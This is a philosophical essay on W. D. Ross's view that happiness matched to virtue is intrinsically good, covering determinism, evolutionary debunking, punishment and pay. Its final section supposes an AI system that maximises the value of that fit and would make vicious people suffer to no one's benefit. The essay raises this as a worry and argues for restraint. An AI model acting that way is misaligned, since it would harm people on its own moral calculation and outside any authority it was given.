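Someone who rejects both replies can still prefer the matched universe, and in that case the calculation supports Ross. If the matched universe seems much better despite its greater inequality, the value of fit must be large enough to outweigh that inequality. But the matched universe is still uncomfortable, because if a good character is itself good fortune, the happiness goes to people who were already fortunate.

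### Whether anyone is responsible for their character

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick asked what we should reward people for. The results of their actions depend partly on luck and inborn talent, and their good dispositions come partly from inheritance and their parents' care. That leaves voluntary effort, but determinists think that earlier causes fix everything we do, including how much effort we make. Sidgwick concluded that, on their view, it cannot be just to make one person happier than another if only outside circumstances made the first a better person. Ideal justice would instead seem to require equal happiness for everyone, and perhaps for every sentient being. He expected this conclusion to be too paradoxical for common sense.

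Sidgwick took no side on whether determinism is true. He thought the answer would make hardly any practical difference, since nobody can separate what a person freely chose from what was due to nature and circumstances. That practical point does not help Ross, because his comparison concerns what would be ideal.

Later sceptics have been less reserved. Nayfeld, in *Faut-il mériter de souffrir pour être puni*, quotes Parfit's statement that "no one could ever deserve to suffer", which he said he believed very strongly. Derk Pereboom argues that what we do and the way we are ultimately result from factors beyond our control. He infers, according to *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, that we are never morally responsible in the "basic desert" sense, which would make us truly deserving of praise or blame. Caruso and Pereboom, in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*,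 explain that claims about basic desert are fundamental because they do not rest on the good that praise and blame may do, such as reconciling people or improving wrongdoers' characters. Ross's claim about fit is fundamental in the same way, so Pereboom's argument bears on it directly.

A more moderate scepticism about moral responsibility does not undermine Ross's argument. *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the view that we never have good enough grounds to judge that a particular person is responsible in the sense that desert requires. That may be a serious problem for courts, but people who compare imaginary universes can stipulate who is responsible for what.

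Ross has another possible reply to Pereboom. Ross's comparison matches happiness to virtue and does not mention free choice, and virtue does not seem to depend on freedom. As Sidgwick observed, courage and justice are no less admirable when we can trace them to inherited dispositions and a careful education. He also thought it paradoxical to ignore such virtues when we judge what someone deserves. So perhaps a kind woman deserves happiness for being kind, however she became kind.

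Pereboom would not accept this, because his argument covers what we are like as well as what we do. He could say that kindness merits admiration but not good weather. *Free will skeptics can have their basic desert and eat it too* defends an intermediate position, that even without free will people may deserve protest, as a fitting response to what they and their actions are like, but not punishment.

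One could divide Ross's judgement in a similar way. Suppose a happy childhood made the saint kind and a brain injury made the villain cruel. Learning this hardly spoils our pleasure in her happiness, but makes it much harder to be glad of his pain. If both reactions are sound, desert based on character supports happiness for the virtuous but not suffering for the vicious. That alone makes the matched universe better, as did counting the saint's pleasure and pain double.

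### Where the preference comes from

Anger at wrongdoers discourages aggression, and gratitude encourages people to help one another, so we would expect human beings to have both feelings whether or not a fit between virtue and happiness has any intrinsic value. If the preference for the universe where the virtuous are happy and the vicious suffer is a by-product of these feelings, it may be no evidence that fit is good. Sidgwick suggested a source of this kind when he described the ideal of rewarding good people as a generalised form of gratitude, and the ideal of making wrongdoers suffer as "Resentment universalised".

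Experiments on punishment support part of this account. In 2002, the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson reported that the sentences people chose for imaginary offenders depended on how serious the offence was, and little on factors that matter for deterrence, such as how hard the offence is to detect. Useful feelings could produce this pattern, since anger may deter best when the angry person does not stop to calculate. But people who correctly perceived what offenders deserve would choose the same sentences. The experiments are evidence against the idea that people want wrongdoers to suffer because they have worked out the benefits, but they do not show whether the wish is justified.

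Ross explained why a belief's origin can count against it. He pointed out that analysing a human body does not make it any less real, but that a belief is different because it can be false. If we can show that a belief comes only from "psychological and non-logical causes", it loses its authority, even though people go on holding it.

The evolutionary objection to Ross's preference is hard to limit to beliefs about desert. Natural selection would also have given us a horror of pain and a special love for our own children, whatever the moral truth. A hedonist who dismisses Ross's preference because of its origin therefore needs some reason to keep the belief that pain is bad. One answer is that we discover the badness of pain by feeling it, while nobody feels the fit between virtue and happiness. This difference is real, but utilitarians also need to show that a stranger's pain matters just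 as much as one's own, and feeling one's own pain does not show that.

The argument may also weaken the wish for bad people to suffer more than the wish for good people to be happy. Sidgwick wrote that people once thought it as clearly right to return injuries as to return benefits, but that moral reflection turned against returning injuries. Plato taught that it is never right to harm anyone, and Christian societies came to accept this about private wrongs, though the demand for retribution survived in popular views of criminal justice. Sidgwick felt "an instinctive and strong moral aversion" to it and thought that educated people were gradually giving it up, though he admitted that it was perhaps still the more ordinary view. Moral reflection has not turned against gratitude in the same way. Ross's test favours the convictions that best survive reflection, so by that test the wish for good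 people to be happy is more secure. But philosophers still defend retributivism more than a century later, so reflection has not settled the matter as Sidgwick expected.

### Better for no one

It is hard to see how one outcome can be better than another if it is better for nobody. Sidgwick made this complaint about punishment, arguing that if we set aside prevention entirely, retribution brings justice into conflict with benevolence because the punishment appears to be "a purely useless evil".

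Ross's verdict is consistent with this principle, because the matched universe is better for the saint. Welfarists, who think the value of an outcome depends only on how well people's lives go, must object in another way. If only pleasure and pain affect welfare, each universe contains one happy life and one miserable life, and welfarists must say that it makes no difference which person has which life. Most people who consider the comparison think it makes a great difference.

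The principle does conflict with the claim that it is better if a solitary villain suffers, which requires k to be greater than 1. A stronger version states that an outcome cannot be better *in any respect* unless it is better for someone. This also rules out smaller values of k, because a solitary villain's pain would improve the fit without benefiting anyone.

Pluralists, who recognize several intrinsic goods, reply that both versions assume what welfarists need to prove, namely that everything good is good for someone. Moore's example of deserved punishment is one possible counterexample. Ross's argument for the value of virtue, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on him reconstructs, is less harsh. He imagined two worlds with equal pleasure, one with virtuous people and one with vicious people, and thought the virtuous world better. A hedonist will object that virtuous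 people would produce more pleasure. Ross therefore added enough disease to the virtuous world to make the totals equal, and still thought it better. The hedonist can answer that virtuous people would look after the sick and find cures, so their world would contain more pleasure in the long run. But Ross can stipulate that the totals are equal over the whole history of both worlds.

If only pleasure is good for people, Ross's virtuous world is better than the vicious one even though its people are no better off. Welfarists can avoid this conclusion by counting virtue as part of welfare. But if they also care about equality, they have a reason to prefer the universe in which the vicious are happy and the virtuous are miserable, because welfare is distributed more equally there.

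Appeals to a good that benefits nobody are common outside philosophy. *The Intrinsic Good of Justice* notes that judges, politicians, religious leaders and crime victims invoke the good of justice every day, and asks whether the idea adds anything to the case for retributivism. A judge who calls a punishment good because justice has been done may just be repeating that the offender deserved it. In 1939 Ross described a good man who is glad when natural laws happen to make virtuous people happy. This objection doesn't apply to him, because there is no act for him to approve.

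## Whether people, states and AI systems should act on desert

A person can be glad that the virtuous are happy without thinking that anyone has to arrange it. Ross thought we have a prima facie duty to match happiness to virtue, but he did not want the state to do this by making wicked people suffer. *Ross on Desert and Punishment* (Moriarty, 2006) quotes Ross's denial that the state should act on the principle of "punishing the vicious, for the sake of doing so".

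### The state's right to punish

In *The Ethics of Punishment*, Ross separated making a law from applying it. Legislators deciding which acts to punish should mostly consider what is useful, such as whether anyone could enforce the law. But the penalty must be in proportion to the offence. It is unjust to attach a savage penalty to a slight offence, even if the temptation is so strong that nothing less would deter people. Ross saw no direct way to convert an amount of guilt into an amount of suffering. He thought an offender should suffer roughly as much as he has made others suffer, a standard based on the harm he did rather than on how vicious he is.

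Ross also held that the state has a prima facie *right* to punish the guilty, but no duty to do so for its own sake. Most of a person's right to life or property depends on his respecting the same right in others. A murderer has lost most of his right to life, so the community may execute him, give him a lesser penalty or spare him, depending on its interests and his own good. Someone who has respected other people's rights keeps his own, so a government that cannot find the culprits wrongs innocent people if it frames them to deter others, however well the deterrent works. Ross allowed that punishing an innocent person might still be right if enough was at stake.

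By making a law, the state promises victims and the public that offenders will not go unpunished, and it promises everyone else that they are safe if they obey. Ross did not think that letting a criminal off breaks a promise to him, since a threat is not a promise. The state's promises give judges a reason to impose the legal penalty, but they don't explain why legislators should threaten punishment in the first place, since legislators could have promised victims only compensation and protection.

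This account does not depend on the value of fit. Ross thought it "half-hearted" to justify punishment solely by saying that crime with suffering is a lesser evil than crime without it. That improvement would be only one of the punishment's countless effects, and we would have no special reason to attend to it.

Moriarty argues that Ross's two main arguments against punishing the vicious for its own sake both fail. Ross's point that punishing single offences may worsen the fit between suffering and vice does seem limited. It is a good objection to using courts to produce that fit, but it would not apply to a state that somehow knew everyone's whole character. Ross would have to rely on his claim about rights to object to punishment by such a state.

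### Legal punishment and moral desert

Retributivists can reply that criminals deserve punishment in a special, legal sense. Hurka accepts this and distinguishes legal desert from both the moral desert in Ross's comparison and the economic desert people appeal to when arguing about pay.

| | Moral desert | Legal desert | Economic desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes people deserving | Virtue or vice over a whole life | A particular crime | Contribution and effort |
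| What they deserve | Happiness or suffering | A penalty, such as years in prison | Income |
| Good deserts, bad deserts or both | Both | Bad only | Good only |

A man who envies his neighbours and enjoys their misfortunes, but never intends to harm them, may be more vicious than a shoplifter, yet only the shoplifter has committed a crime. Luck also affects what punishment people deserve. If two people shoot at their intended victims and one misses, the one who misses deserves the lesser punishment for attempted murder, although he is just as vicious. Criminal law also doesn't reward virtue, so a saint and a moderately decent person are equally innocent under it.

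Ross's account of rights explains why the envious man should be left alone, since he has not violated anyone's rights. A state that tried to match happiness to virtue would have a reason to make him miserable, and perhaps to release a thief whose life had been hard enough already. Few people would want to live in such a state. *Accountability in Criminal Justice* (2023) similarly argues that criminal law exists to uphold citizens' equal right to be free from criminal violation, and that philosophers are mistaken to equate this with giving wrongdoers the punishment they morally deserve.

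Hurka still gives legal desert a role, partly as a reason for leniency. On his curves, the good of giving a guilty person the right punishment is smaller than the evil of giving the same punishment to an innocent one. This supports the common view that courts should worry more about convicting the innocent than about acquitting the guilty.

He also uses comparative desert to explain an argument against the American death penalty. Opponents say that black murderers are more likely to receive it than white murderers whose crimes are similar. If everyone on death row deserves to be there, and the unfairness lies in who escapes the penalty, noncomparative desert gives no reason to spare anyone, but comparative desert does. The legal scholar David Dolinko objects that the same argument applies to prison sentences. They will be discriminatory too, so the state would have to keep reducing them until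 no punishment remained.

Hurka replies that each further reduction in a sentence loses more desert value than the last. Suppose that murder deserves 25 years, that a sentence *s* years too short loses s²/10 units of desert value, and that removing a disparity is worth 5 units. Cutting the sentence from 25 years to 20 loses 2.5 units, so it is worthwhile. Cutting it again to 15 loses another 7.5, so the state should stop at 20. Murderers whom the police never catch are a harder case for Hurka, because nobody thinks their escape is a reason to abolish severe punishments. He suggests that we object more to a disparity the state causes than to one it merely allows.

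### Income

Most people think desert should affect pay as well as punishment. Miller points out in *Sidgwick and Rawls on Distributive Justice and Desert* that this explains why they object to racial and gender pay gaps and to favouritism in promotions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls rejected desert as a basis for economic shares and replaced it with what Miller calls legitimate entitlement. Roughly, people may claim what just institutions have led them to expect, but there is no prior fact about what they deserve that the institutions must match.

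Rawls spent most of his discussion attacking the view that people deserve income for being virtuous. Hurka answers that defenders of economic desert do not hold this view, because virtue deserves happiness and not money. But Ross came close to holding it. His duty of justice in *The Right and the Good* covers happiness "or … the means thereto", which include money. He added that many existing injustices are due to a social and economic system we have taken part in, so the duty to make amends strengthens the duty of justice. Taken literally, Ross's duty of justice would give the state a reason to tax unkind people more heavily. Officials would have to inspect people's characters, and everyone would have a financial motive for seeming kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Ross suggests that a fair distribution of wealth and income may be separate from, and more important than,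 matching happiness to virtue.

Hurka bases economic desert on contribution multiplied by effort. Someone who works hard at counting blades of grass contributes nothing and so deserves no pay. Someone whose skin painlessly gives off a pleasant scent also deserves no pay, because that takes no effort. If we added contribution and effort instead, both people would deserve some pay.

Samuel Scheffler defends Rawls by arguing that desert is the wrong kind of idea for economics. He says that what a person deserves depends only on facts about that person, which makes desert suitable for criminal justice. But the value of someone's work depends on how many other people can do it and on what everyone wants. A doctor contributes far more as the only doctor on an island than as one of fifty.

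Hurka accepts these facts and builds them into his definition of a person's contribution, which is the difference between how well other people's preferences are satisfied when she works and how well they would be if she stopped and other workers adjusted. He also thinks economic desert is only comparative. If one worker contributes twice as much as another with equal effort, she should earn twice as much, but it makes no difference to desert whether they earn $20 and $10 an hour or $200 and $100. He cites athletes, who rarely complain about a stable pay scale until a rival of equal ability gets a raise.

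This seems a good answer to Scheffler, but it leaves economic desert with little connection to Ross's two universes. On this view, a greedy surgeon deserves as much pay as a kind one who does the same work, so preferring the universe in which the virtuous are happy does not by itself give anyone a reason to accept Hurka's view of pay. Hurka's theory also lets income depend on talent, which is partly luck. He replies that legal desert depends on luck too, as the two gunmen show, so Rawls cannot use luck to reject economic desert while keeping legal desert, though a critic could reject both.

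Any such theory will be hard to put into practice. Sidgwick found that neither a market economy nor a socialist one would reward desert accurately. Miller warns against concluding from this that nobody deserves anything, since an ideal can be sound even if no known institution achieves it.

### Private people and altruism

Private people can act on desert in ways that states cannot. They know their friends' characters better than a court does, and they can reward kindness with company, help or thanks. But Ross thought the duty not to harm others was more stringent than the duty to do good, so a slightly better match between virtue and happiness would not justify making vicious people suffer.

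Even encouraging virtue can worsen the fit between happiness and desert. The philosopher Clancy notes that if we encourage people to make altruistic sacrifices, we promote virtue but also leave virtuous people worse off than they deserve. Suppose a woman deserves 10 units of happiness and has 10. She gives up 6 so that a stranger can gain 8. Her sacrifice makes her more virtuous, so she now deserves 12 but has only 4.

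Whether the world's total misfit increases depends on how much the stranger deserved. If he deserved 10 and had only 2, his gap of 8 has closed, but the total is unchanged because the shortfall has moved to someone more virtuous. If he deserved 2 and had 2, he now has 8 too many, and the total rises from 0 to 16. There are 2 more units of happiness in the world, but if each unit of misfit is as bad as half a unit of pain, the change is worth 2 − 8 = −6 before we count her virtue.

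On Ross's 1930 ranking, her virtue outweighs her loss, because no amount of happiness can equal virtue. Anyone who finds that ranking too extreme has to weigh the two against each other. Other people can ease the conflict by making up her loss afterwards, as when friends help someone who has spent years nursing a parent. This does not make her sacrifice less virtuous, provided she did not make it for the reward.

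### AI systems

Researchers have tested whether AI models can predict ordinary judgements about desert. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ETHICS, a dataset of short moral examples labelled by crowd workers. In one task, a model decides whether it is reasonable to say that someone deserves something for a given reason. A tenant could reasonably say that she deserves her deposit back because she left the flat clean, but not because she likes the colour blue.

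A model could get every such example right without any view about Ross's two universes. The tenant should get her deposit back because of her agreement with the landlord, however unkind she is. Ross would have put her claim under the duty to keep promises.

A system that tried to maximise the value of fit would be more worrying. If misfit counts for more than pain, unit for unit (k above 1 in the earlier formula), the system would have a reason to make vicious people suffer even when nobody else benefited. Uncertainty about k might not prevent this. If the system assigned a 90% chance to k being 0 and a 10% chance to k being 20, the expected value of k would be 2, and the system would inflict suffering that was probably pointless by its own estimate.

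Ross's duty not to harm would restrain an AI system that acts on desert, but he thought a large enough good could outweigh that duty. His account of punishment gives a stronger reason for restraint. Vicious people who have respected everyone's rights keep their own rights, and Ross gave the right to punish those who have violated others' rights to officials acting within their jurisdiction.
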